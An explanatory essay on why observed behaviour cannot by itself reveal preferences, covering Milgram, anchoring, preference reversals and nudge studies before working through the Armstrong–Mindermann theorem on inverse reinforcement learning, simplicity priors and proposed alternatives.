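When participants could choose the shock level, the average shock stayed below 60 volts. If we treat going to 450 volts as a single choice, the logit rule gives a reward for going on of +0.51σ in the baseline and −3.66σ in the free-choice version. An observer who saw only the baseline would infer that people mildly prefer to give the strongest shock, while one who saw only the free-choice version would infer that they are strongly averse to it.

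Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, so comparing any two gives weak evidence. Haslam and colleagues therefore analysed 21 versions together, with 740 participants, and found that eight features of the situation affected obedience. These included how directive the experimenter was, how close the learner sat and whether others refused.

Nobody can ethically repeat Milgram's full procedure today. In a partial replication published in 2009, Jerry Burger stopped every participant just after the learner first demanded to be released. He found that 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version (quoted in Econlib, 2017), a difference that could be due to chance. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, also stopped at 150 volts. They found that 90% of participants who only tested the learner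 pressed all ten switches, compared with 77.5% of those who had first taught him the material. This difference could also be due to chance.

In other recent work, obedience was high and some changes in the situation had little effect on it. FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2025 experiment by Grzyb and colleagues in which obedience was close to Milgram's, regardless of the location or the stated purpose of the research. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which people obeyed women and men equally. The shortened procedure does not show how many people would now go to 450 volts.

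Milgram's best-known obedience rates are also partly the result of deliberate design. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) draws on historical research suggesting that he adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience, and argues that he reported the results selectively. The article still accepts that the experiments show that situations influence behavior. Its criticism applies mainly to treating 62.5% as a fact about human nature, and the table includes a similar warning.

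### Anchors, bets and defaults

Milgram's participants were under pressure, but much milder features of a situation can also affect choices, such as a number someone has just read. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed six products to 55 business students and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. They had a reason to answer honestly because a random procedure could turn either answer into a real purchase.

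Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Across the six products, the top fifth offered between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much as the bottom fifth. Although the digits affected how much students offered, more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. In another experiment, students heard an unpleasant noise and named the payment they would need to hear it again. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40 cents.

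The consistency tests that economists use can miss the influence of an arbitrary number on someone's choices. Someone who remembers their earlier answers and keeps later ones in line with them will pass Afriat's test, even if the number determined their first answer. Ariely and colleagues conclude that orderly choices need not reveal true preferences.

An anchor's effect depends on whether people take the number as a hint about the price. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price, asked whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and then asked for their lowest selling price. People with the highest fifth of rolls asked for only 7% more than people with the lowest fifth, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also reviewed 19 studies that used real payments.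 Anchors had an effect where participants could have taken the number as a hint about the price, but not in the few studies that made it obvious that the number was random. In one earlier experiment that used social security digits, about a third of participants thought their digits were informative, though a researcher might consider them random.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, defends the original paper. Its statistical check found that selective reporting was unlikely to explain such strong results, and one of the blog's writers repeats the social security experiment with students every year. That is compatible with what Ioannidis and colleagues found, because the classroom version uses the same kind of digits. But anchoring in the field may be weak even where a number could seem informative. FORRT's *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing* records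 a failed replication by Li and colleagues (2025), who studied what residents would pay for technology to manage water runoff. They estimated an effect of 3.4%, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Even the way an observer asks about a preference can change the answer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like these:

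- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Both bets have an expected value of about $3.95. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. Of 173 participants, 127 (73%) did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. If a price measures what a bet is worth to someone, a person who prices the safe bet at $4 and the risky one at $5 prefers the risky bet. But their choice implies that they prefer the safe one.

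Random errors don't explain the pattern well, since most participants never made the opposite reversal. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) set out to discredit the finding by adding real payments and other controls, but the reversals persisted. An observer who uses a person's prices to infer their preferences will therefore infer a different ranking of the same bets than one who uses that person's choices.

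Defaults also affect choices outside the laboratory. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically unless they opted out. Earlier recruits had to sign up. Participation was 49% among people hired in the year before the change and 86% among those hired after it. Most of those enrolled automatically also kept the default contribution and the default fund, a combination that hardly anyone had chosen before.

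The study compared successive groups of recruits rather than randomly assigned ones, but a change in hiring would have to be unusual to produce a gap of 37 percentage points. Under the logit rule, the two rates imply that the new form raised the reward for saving by 1.86σ, nearly as large as the shift of 2.23σ between Ana's two rates.

### How large the effects usually are

Researchers call such changes *nudges* when they alter how a choice is presented without forbidding anything or changing prices much. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined about 450 estimates from more than 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as small to medium.

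Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied the same year, in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*. Journals tend to publish successful experiments, and a small experiment usually succeeds only if the measured effect happens to be large, so the average of published results is too high. After correcting for this, Maier and colleagues estimated the average at 0.04, with an uncertainty range of zero to 0.14. The size of the correction depends on assumptions about unpublished results. Mertens and colleagues had also found signs of bias but judged it moderate. Both groups found that effects vary widely, so some nudges could work well even if the average is near zero.

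In *RCTs to Scale*, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided much of the bias from selective publication by obtaining the full record of trials from two organisations that run them for American governments. The record included 126 trials covering 23 million people. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication.

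A shift of that size hardly changes the preferences we infer. Moving a rate from 50% to 51.4%, for example, would change the inferred reward by less than 0.06σ. However, DellaVigna and Linos left out changes of default, and most of the trials tested things like letters and reminders, so their average is no reason to expect the 37-point gap in retirement saving to shrink to a point or two.

Psychologists have also argued about whether situations affect behaviour more than lasting differences between people do. In 1968 Walter Mischel pointed out that personality scores predict behaviour poorly, with correlations that seldom exceed 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Later critics put the upper limit at 0.40. In *Lack of Character*, the philosopher Doris (2002) used such findings to argue that most people lack the steady character traits that moral philosophers often assume.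 One of his examples is an experiment in which passers-by in a hurry were less likely to help a man in distress than those with time to spare.

*The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by David Funder, who argued the other side, gives several replies. With a correlation of 0.40, an observer can predict correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Funder and Daniel Ozer converted classic situational effects to correlations and found that they were no larger. The effect of hurry in the passer-by experiment was 0.39, and the effects in two of Milgram's variations were 0.36 and 0.42. A later review put the typical situational effect in social psychology at 0.21. Funder adds that people can keep their places relative to one another while everyone's behaviour changes. For instance, the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative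 in a queue.

Suppose a colleague in the canteen takes cake on 90% of visits when it is by the till and on 49% when it is at the back. Under the logit rule, moving the cake affects the colleague and Ana equally, and the colleague's reward for cake is 0.81σ higher than Ana's in either place. If their choices are equally noisy, an observer could reasonably say that the colleague likes cake more. But the observer can't tell from that comparison whether Ana would rather have cake than go without it.

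### What pooling does to the inference

Funder also argues that behaviour averaged over many occasions is more predictable than any single act, because the ups and downs cancel out. Averaging is a good way to predict how Ana will behave over the coming year, as long as the canteen keeps putting the cake in each place equally often, but it is a risky way to infer what she wants.

An observer might record whether Ana takes cake but not where it stands. If the cake stands at the back on half of her visits, the pooled rate is 55%, and the logit rule gives a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45) = +0.20, in units of σ. The observer concludes that she likes cake. If it stands at the back on three quarters of her visits, the pooled rate is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 30% = 42.5%. The reward difference is −0.30, and the observer concludes that she would rather go without.

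| Visits with cake by the till | Pooled rate | Inferred reward for cake (in σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | +1.39 |
| 75% | 67.5% | +0.73 |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 42.5% | −0.30 |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |

Ana behaves the same way in every row. Her inferred preference changes sign when the cake is by the till on 40% of visits, and the canteen staff decide how often it is there. Collecting more data makes the error harder to notice. After 1,000 visits, +0.20 and −0.30 would each be more than three standard errors from zero, so an observer with either record would report a statistically significant result.

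Milgram's experiments show the same problem with real data. Haslam and colleagues give an overall obedience rate of 43.6% across the 21 versions. Under the logit rule, that rate implies a mild preference for stopping, while the rate in the baseline version alone implies a mild preference for going on. The overall rate depends on which versions Milgram chose to run and how many people he put in each. This didn't harm Haslam and colleagues' analysis, because they were studying the situations, but it would mislead anyone who took the pooled rate as a measure of what participants wanted.

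An observer who records where the cake stands avoids the arbitrary average but gets two conflicting estimates. Methods for combining choices made under several frames also need assumptions about which choices to trust.

### Three readings of a shift

The gap between Ana's rates may mean that the situation changed what the options were worth to her, because she has to walk to get cake when it's at the back. If so, an assistant that does the walking for her should bring her cake.

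Alternatively, the situation may have caused her to make a mistake. The assistant should bring cake if she makes the mistake at the back, but not if she makes it at the till.

Ana may also have arrived with no preference about cake and formed one because of where it was placed. Ariely and colleagues interpret anchoring this way. They suppose people start with a range of acceptable prices, settle on one under the influence of whatever they happen to encounter, and then stick to it. If Ana formed her preference this way, the assistant has no earlier preference to discover, and how it presents her lunch may determine what she wants.

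Researchers disagree over the same possibilities in the experiments. Milgram thought that many participants feared seeming arrogant and rude if they stopped. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that supports this view. An average of 11% of participants went to the end in versions where they could stop without openly defying the experimenter, compared with 55% in the other versions. Participants may therefore have wanted, in part, to avoid a confrontation.

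Many of them also seem to have acted against their own values. They sweated, trembled and protested while they obeyed. One man who had given high voltages wrote a year later that he was appalled by his capacity for obedience. Each step was only 15 volts above the last, so no single switch was an obvious place to stop.

Recordings of the sessions make it harder to accept a rival explanation, that participants obeyed because they believed in the experiment's scientific purpose. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports on David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 tapes. Participants who went to 450 volts broke the rules of the memory test in 48.4% of their shock sequences, often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming. Those who eventually refused had broken the rules in 30.6% of theirs. People who cared about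 the memory research would presumably have run the test properly, although stress could also have made them careless.

The anchoring results can likewise help show whether a number changes people's preferences or their beliefs. If any number could create a preference, an obviously random one should work too, but Ioannidis and colleagues found that it didn't in the studies they reviewed. They suggest that people mistake the number for useful information about the price, which would be a false belief rather than a new preference, but they caution that few studies have used obviously random numbers.

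All these arguments rely on evidence other than the choices themselves, such as participants' distress, their later remarks or what they knew about a die. The record of Ana's visits contains no such evidence. Even with it, the observer would need a normative assumption to decide, for example, whether to respect fear of seeming rude as a value or discount it as a weakness.

### The redescription problem

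An observer can also count "cake by the till" and "cake at the back" as different goods, each with its own fixed reward. Ana's choices then don't conflict, so the rational-actor assumption holds for her after all.

Unfortunately, it would also have held for any other pair of rates, because the observer has one adjustable reward for each rate. The shopper who bought pears when pears were expensive and apples when apples were expensive likewise becomes consistent if "pears on an expensive day" are a separate good. Preference reversals also disappear if a bet that someone prices counts as a different thing from a bet that someone chooses. If every change of situation creates a new good, no choices are inconsistent, so the rational-actor assumption rules out no behavior.

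Never redescribing a person's options is no better, as the economist Amartya Sen (1993) showed in *Internal Consistency of Choice*. A dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. If we describe her options only as an apple or nothing, her preference reverses because of an apple she doesn't eat. But she is being polite, and taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two.

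In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would decline if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. The person learns something about the acquaintance from the extra option. Sen concludes that judging whether a set of choices is consistent requires looking beyond the choices to what the person is trying to achieve.

The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes should count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Ana can reasonably care about a walk, so cake with a walk may count as a separate outcome. It is harder to see why she should care that the cake stood near a till, if the distance and everything else were the same. The rule gives sensible answers here, but only because it relies on a normative assumption about what is reasonable to want.

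In inverse reinforcement learning, the programmer often makes this decision implicitly by choosing which features the reward may depend on. If those features include the cake's position, the program will treat the whole shift as part of what Ana wants; otherwise, it will have to treat the shift as error. The model of Google Maps trips came close to full redescription by giving every stretch of road its own reward.

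Detailed descriptions of the options can fit past choices very well, but they are less useful for predicting choices in new situations. If the canteen staff put the cake on a trolley, an observer who treats cake in each position as a separate good can't predict whether Ana will take it, because she has never been offered cake from a trolley.

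## The proof that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality

An observer who splits the options finely enough can fit any record of choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the problem remains even when the options are fixed. Every reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour, because some planner will always produce that behaviour from that reward function. The two also argued that preferring simple explanations would not solve the problem. The proof takes only a few lines, but the argument about simplicity is longer, and one important step in it is a conjecture.

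### An observer who has seen everything

The proof assumes that the observer knows the environment, meaning which states exist and where each action leads, and the person's whole policy. A policy covers every state, including those the person will never meet, so it contains the result of any experiment the observer might run. An observer with Ana's policy knows whether she would take cake from a trolley, at double the price or on an order form filled in the day before, so missing data can't be the reason if her preferences are still unclear.

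This differs from the ambiguity that remains when the person chooses rationally. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the reward is then ambiguous only up to shaping. A second environment can reduce this ambiguity because the observer knows the planner. When the planner is unknown, a second environment only adds entries to the policy, and some planner can account for those too.

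In the formal set-up, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the person always does the same thing in the same state, which shortens the notation without affecting the results.

We can simplify Ana's example to match. Suppose a bowl of fruit stands in the middle of the canteen. Ana always takes cake when it is by the till and fruit when the cake is at the back.

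### Why every reward function fits

Their Theorem 1 is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This holds because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, including R.

The theorem doesn't depend on a planner like this one, which looks like a cheat because it ignores what the person wants. A planner is like a long list that gives a policy for every possible reward function. The entry for R has to be the observed policy, but every other entry is free. So the planner could be perfectly rational for all the reward functions that Ana doesn't have, and produce her actual behaviour only for the one she does have.

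The second half of the theorem is that for any planner capable of producing π, some reward function makes it do so. Behaviour therefore rules out only planners that could not have produced it, such as one that always picks fruit. Behaviour usually doesn't rule out the logit rule, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* accepts that if people don't choose by that rule, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but the reward need not be theirs.

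Here are five planner-reward pairs that fit the simplified Ana exactly.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Where her choices are mistakes | What an assistant should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake when it is by the till, fruit when the cake is at the back | Takes what she wants most | Nowhere | Whatever she would have taken |
| Fruit, always | Grabs cake if it is within reach, and otherwise takes what she wants most | By the till | Fruit every day |
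| Cake, always | Overlooks anything at the back, and otherwise takes what she wants most | At the back | Cake every day |
| Nothing: every reward is 0 | Takes cake if it is by the till, and otherwise fruit | Nowhere | Anything, or nothing |
| Fruit when the cake is by the till, cake when it is at the back | Takes what she wants least | Everywhere | The opposite of what she would have taken |

Most people would find the middle rows and perhaps the top one believable, and dismiss the other two. Nothing in Ana's record supports that judgement. An assistant that was told to save money and believed she wanted nothing would stop bringing her lunch.

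The problem arises even for agents much simpler than humans. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal account of the result, Armstrong describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button repeatedly and switch to another whenever an outsider presses a third. The agent may want to press the original button, in which case the outsider is interfering. It may want to press the other one and need the outsider's help to do so. Or the outsider may be changing which button it enjoys. All three accounts fit, even though we know everything the agent will ever do.

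### How badly an assistant can do

An assistant that can't identify Ana's reward function might still look for a safe way to act. A result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that receive unreliable reward signals, limits how safe it can be. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. With no information about which signals are faulty, the robot can't know whether to stay there or leave to bake cakes, because either reward could be false.

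Armstrong and Mindermann observe that inferring preferences puts an assistant in the same position. Ana's behaviour is a distorted version of the behaviour that would serve her best, and the assistant doesn't know the distortion. The bound then says that for any policy π the assistant might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

In words, some reward function makes the assistant's regret at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

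The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M be the most total reward any policy can earn under R, let m be the least, and let v be what the assistant's policy earns. The assistant's regret under R is M − v. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m, the assistant earns −v, and its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the assistant does, so at least one is half of M − m or more. M − m is also the largest regret any policy can have under R, so choosing the R that maximizes it gives the bound.

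With a single lunch to serve, the worst possible regret is 2, from serving something worth −1 when the alternative was worth 1.

| What the assistant does | Regret if cake is worth 1 and fruit −1 | Regret if fruit is worth 1 and cake −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always serves cake | 0 | 2 |
| Always serves fruit | 2 | 0 |
| Serves cake 70% of the time | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 2, as the proof requires. Tossing a coin has the smallest worst case, and it meets the bound exactly.

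Copying Ana's choices does not solve the problem. If she always takes what she wants least, an assistant that copies her has a regret of 2 at every lunch.

This bound describes the worst case, in which the observer has no grounds for being 90% sure of anything. An observer who is 90% sure that Ana prefers cake should serve it, because the expected regret is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, compared with 1 for tossing a coin.

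The bound was also the less original part of the paper. A reviewer of the version submitted to NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound. The reviewer advised putting more weight on the part about simplicity (NeurIPS, 2018).

### Where the observer's confidence comes from

To become 90% sure, the observer needs to know how likely Ana's behaviour would be under each reward function. By the rules of probability,

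P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p).

The last term is the probability the observer assigns to each planner before seeing anything. Without it, the left-hand side is undefined, and behaviour can't count as evidence for one reward function over another.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this term. Suppose the observer considers two reward functions equally likely, one in which Ana always wants cake and one in which she always wants fruit. The observer also considers two planners, giving a 90% chance to the one in which she overlooks whatever is at the back and a 10% chance to the one in which she grabs any cake within reach.

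Her behaviour rules out two of the four combinations. A cake lover who grabs what is within reach would also have fetched cake from the back, and a fruit lover who overlooks the back would have taken fruit at the till. That leaves the cake lover who overlooks the back and the fruit lover who grabs, at odds of nine to one, so the observer is now 90% sure that Ana prefers cake. The observer started with the same 90% for the planner, so Ana's behaviour has linked the two questions without answering either.

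Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's point that no description of what *is* the case implies what *ought* to be without an added assumption. Here behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

The reward function describes what Ana wants, but it also sets the standard by which some of her choices count as mistakes, and an assistant will use it to decide what to do for her. A record of what she does doesn't contain that standard, so the comparison is reasonable even though what Ana wants may seem like a plain fact about her.

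The added assumption can be fairly modest. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume only that the person is still learning. In one version, the person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time, and in another, their choices come to follow the Boltzmann pattern. Some methods of inferring the reward then have guarantees, but the researchers prove that others cannot have any.

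### Why short explanations include the wrong ones

Results like Theorem 1 are called No Free Lunch theorems. The best-known ones show that no method of learning or searching does better than any other across all conceivable problems. They rarely worry practitioners, who assume that the world is fairly simple. If a thousand points lie on a line, for example, it is sensible to fit the line, even though infinitely many other curves pass through the same points.

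The same remedy looks promising for Ana. Suppose she ticks fruit on an order form for the next day's lunch. We would expect this if she always wants fruit. If she always wants cake, the observer has to add an extra assumption, perhaps that she orders fruit to look disciplined in front of the canteen staff. After a few dozen such assumptions, the cake explanation would be much longer than the fruit explanation, and the observer could reject it by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

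Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. A thousand nines in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a thousand die rolls almost always have high complexity because the program has to list them. A *simplicity prior* gives each explanation a starting probability that falls as its program gets longer, usually by half for each additional bit.

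The complexity of a planner-reward pair is then the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Among the pairs that fit a policy π are three that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate:

- The reward is 0 for everything, and an *indifferent* planner returns π whatever the reward.
- The reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for all others, and a *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
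- The reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for all others, and an *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

In the canteen, they correspond to an Ana who wants nothing, one whose taste depends on where the cake is, and one who takes what she wants least. With only two situations, a taste that depends on location is believable, since she may dislike the walk. It is less believable when the policy covers her whole life, because if she trips on the stairs, the greedy planner's reward function gives her a reward of 1 for tripping.

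These degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that fits the policy. Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to any pair that fits gives a program that produces the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Adding a few lines to that shortest program turns it into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, the added lines ignore the reward and run the policy. For the greedy planner, they run the policy, assign a reward of 1 to the action it produces and 0 to the rest, and then choose the action with the highest reward.

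Suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy has ten million characters and each conversion adds at most 200. Then every pair that fits the policy has at least 9,999,800 characters. The degenerate pairs have at most 10,000,200, so preferring shorter programs will not eliminate them.

The greedy pair resembles the trivial reward estimate for Boltzmann-rational choosers, which is the logarithm of the policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes this estimate as a particularly simple member of the family of rewards that fit. The estimate is harmless because the observer knows the planner and can work from the estimate towards the person's own reward. An observer who doesn't know the planner can't do this.

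### How much depends on the programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. For any two languages, the complexities of an object differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But that amount can be as large as we like. Someone could design a language in which Occam's razor picks the correct planner-reward pair for Ana, because the single character "0" stands for that pair and every other pair takes billions of characters.

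Armstrong and Mindermann deal with this by restricting their result to "reasonable" languages. They call a language *c-reasonable* if neither the conversions above nor the sign change described below can lengthen a pair by more than c. In such a language, the degenerate pairs are at most c longer than the shortest pair that fits the behaviour. They admit that how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable is a matter of intuition.

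The specially designed language is a weak objection, because its designer had to know the answer beforehand. The size of c is a stronger objection. The same NeurIPS reviewer complained that the submitted version put no upper limit on a similar constant, and that the number of pairs within that distance of the simplest grows exponentially with it. With a large constant, a pair could be within that distance and still rank only among the simplest 2^1000.

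Under a simplicity prior that halves with each bit, a pair that is 100 bits longer than another starts out 2^100 times less probable, so the two are far from tied. If the correct pair were the shortest, the prior would strongly favour it over degenerate pairs only slightly longer. The best answer to this objection is that gaps smaller than c mean little, because another equally reasonable language could reverse the order. An observer who used them would be relying more on the choice of language than on anything about Ana.

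### A reward function and its negative

The result on simplicity that I find hardest to dismiss concerns the correct pair itself, whatever it is.

 For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p, which treats every reward function as if it were its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Now give the opposite planner the opposite reward function. The two changes cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

So if a pair fits Ana's behaviour, its opposite fits too. Suppose that in one pair she always wants cake but overlooks anything at the back. In the opposite pair she always wants fruit, pursues the reverse of what she wants, and overlooks anything at the back. An assistant should bring her cake every day if the first pair is correct and fruit every day if the second is, yet the two programs are practically the same length because the opposite only adds two minus signs.

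A program doesn't specify whether its numbers are rewards or costs, so the version without the minus signs can't be preferred just because it is a little shorter. Control engineers usually work with costs to minimise, and they would consider a planner that seeks the lowest number sensible. Deciding which reading applies to Ana requires a normative assumption, though an easy one to make.

In the discussion below Armstrong's informal account, readers suggested that if one easy assumption removes the opposite pairs, a few more might remove the other bad ones. One reader said that he had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which is enough to rule out the idea that he does what he wants least. Armstrong agreed that such remarks eliminate particular pairs. But he expected many pairs simpler than the correct one to remain, so anyone who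 added enough remarks to leave only the correct pair would in effect have written it out by hand. The reader thought that a reasonable set of examples would leave few harmful reward functions. They disagreed about how much would remain, and neither had a way to count it.

### Is the sensible explanation longer?

To conclude that Occam's razor would lead an observer to a degenerate pair, we also need to know that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones by more than c. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove this. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about what is rational, a condition they can't define formally, and they state the claim as Conjecture 9. FHI, the Oxford institute where Armstrong worked, treated the conjecture as proved when it announced that the two had shown that a system favouring simple hypotheses would settle on incorrect ones.

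Their main argument is that a sensible pair contains a great deal of information about mistakes. An observer can use any pair to compute the person's regret in every state. The answer is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the person either never makes a mistake or makes one every time. A sensible pair gives a complicated answer, which has to include details such as how strongly an arbitrary number influences what people will pay, why the influence seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are most susceptible.

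They add that much of this information isn't in the policy. People judge rationality differently. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A sensible pair for Ana would therefore also contain information about whoever drew it up. Finally, philosophers have studied rationality for thousands of years, and nobody has found a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

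These arguments don't rule out that the sensible pair is the shortest way to produce Ana's policy. The pair is very complex, but so is the policy. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) restates the result as the pair containing more information than the policy, but the shortest way to produce something can contain more information than the thing itself. For example, the law of gravity and the planets' starting positions together contain more information than a table of where the planets stood every night for a thousand years, since we can also use them to work out what would have happened with one more planet. Yet a program that uses the law may well be the shortest way to print the table.

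If people's minds contain something like wants and a planning process, the shortest program that produces their behaviour might include both. An observer could then recover the mistakes from the policy after all. But that would require a short procedure for doing so, and the long failure to find one is some evidence that none exists. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can search through programs in order of length, for human behaviour or anything else.

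The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the constant also called this step a strong assumption without justification, but expected the central claim to hold and raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation. That seems fair. The conjecture is plausible, and the case against using Occam's razor doesn't depend on it alone, since the correct pair and its opposite are equally simple whether or not the conjecture is true.

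### Other ways to measure simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so counting running time might be a way to penalise the greedy pair. To choose among ten actions, the greedy planner computes the reward of each, and each time the reward function runs the whole policy to check whether the action matches. The pair therefore takes about ten times as long as the policy.

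Armstrong and Mindermann considered two measures that add a penalty for computing time to the length of the program. Neither changes the result for the indifferent planner, which runs the policy once and ignores the reward. The result also holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if planners can read the reward function's code. A planner could then detect code that only checks whether an action matches the policy, and run the policy once instead. They only sketch the proof for these pairs, but the indifferent planner alone is enough to show that penalising computing time does not solve the problem.

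Limiting the complexity of just the planner or just the reward function is no better, because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be, and no reward function is simpler than a reward of zero. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs but still allow mixtures of them. For example, on days when the cake is by the till, Ana could want nothing and act from habit, and on all other days she could want exactly what she takes. An observer can divide the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any proportion by choosing which days belong to which part. Armstrong and Mindermann also say that most proposals of this kind seem to come from a wish to avoid the theorem and not from any theory of how people choose.

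In an introduction to Armstrong's informal account, the researcher Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to one measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, and doesn't clearly extend to the techniques that machine learning researchers use to keep models simple. Shah still takes the proof as a sign that those techniques would fail too.

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, proposes a more principled alternative that compares a reward function with the skill needed to pursue it. The reward function's score is the length of the shortest policy that earns at least as much of that reward as the observed policy does, minus the length of the reward function itself. A high score means the goal is easy to state and hard to achieve, and that the observed agent achieves it.

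Suppose that the goal of winning at chess takes 5,000 bits to write down, and that the shortest program that plays as well as a certain champion takes a million. "Wants to win" then scores the difference, 995,000. A function that rewards each of the champion's actual moves takes about a million bits itself, so it scores roughly zero. A reward of zero for everything also scores about zero, because any trivial policy does equally well. "Wants to lose" scores no better, since a program that plays the first legal move would lose more often than the champion does. The measure therefore rejects both the degenerate pairs and the opposite pair.

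It does so by assuming that people are good at getting what they want, which is an assumption about the planner. This assumption is reasonable for a chess champion, but it tells us little about Ana, because picking up the nearest snack takes no skill under any reward function.

Even for skilled agents, Kosoy expects the inference to be accurate only in the limit of optimal behaviour, where nobody could improve on the agent's choices. With a less capable agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy also conjectured that an optimal agent's goal is essentially unique. This is false as stated, because we can change the rewards that follow an action the agent never takes without changing its behaviour. Other versions of the conjecture may still be true.

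### How people manage to read each other

The most natural objection is that people constantly judge what others want from what they do, and often agree. A colleague who sees Ana glance at the cake, sigh and take an apple has a fair idea of what she wants. If behaviour can't reveal preferences, it is hard to see how people make these judgements.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. People who agree about Ana must therefore share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. The assumption is so obvious that programmers may build it into a system without noticing, for instance when they label data or correct what look like plain errors.

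This explains why people agree, but it doesn't show that they are right. Two colleagues who both assume that a sigh means regret will agree about Ana whether or not she regrets anything. The explanation is also in some tension with the argument for Conjecture 9, which relies on people's disagreements about what is rational. Both can be true if people share the broad assumptions and differ over the details, but then the shared assumptions may not be enough to identify a single pair.

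Asking Ana what she wants does not solve the problem, because speech and writing are behaviour too, as Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences*. The theorem would still apply to an observer who knew the policies of everyone alive and had read everything they ever wrote. One simple explanation of all that text is that people are always rational and write whatever serves their purposes, as a dishonest politician does. To treat "I like cake" as a sincere report, the observer has to assume something about when people mean what they say, as we do without effort.

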